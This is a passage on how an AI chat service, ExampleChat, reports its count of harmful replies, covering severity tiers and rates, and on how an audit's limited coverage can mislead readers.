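The ExampleChat statement gives the total of 390,000 replies in its first paragraph for this reason. But a total can also make the harm look worse than it is, so readers need the severity tiers too. About 320,000 of those replies were minor and about 70,000 were serious. Many readers will find the count of serious replies more useful than either the total or the rate of 3.9 per 100,000.

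An audit could add to the false reassurance. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors check. A headline such as "independently audited: 99.996% of replies safe" would be accurate for ExampleChat's sampled traffic, but the auditors might have seen none of the excluded 20%. The company should state that exclusion and the level of assurance next to the rate, where a journalist who copies the number will see them.
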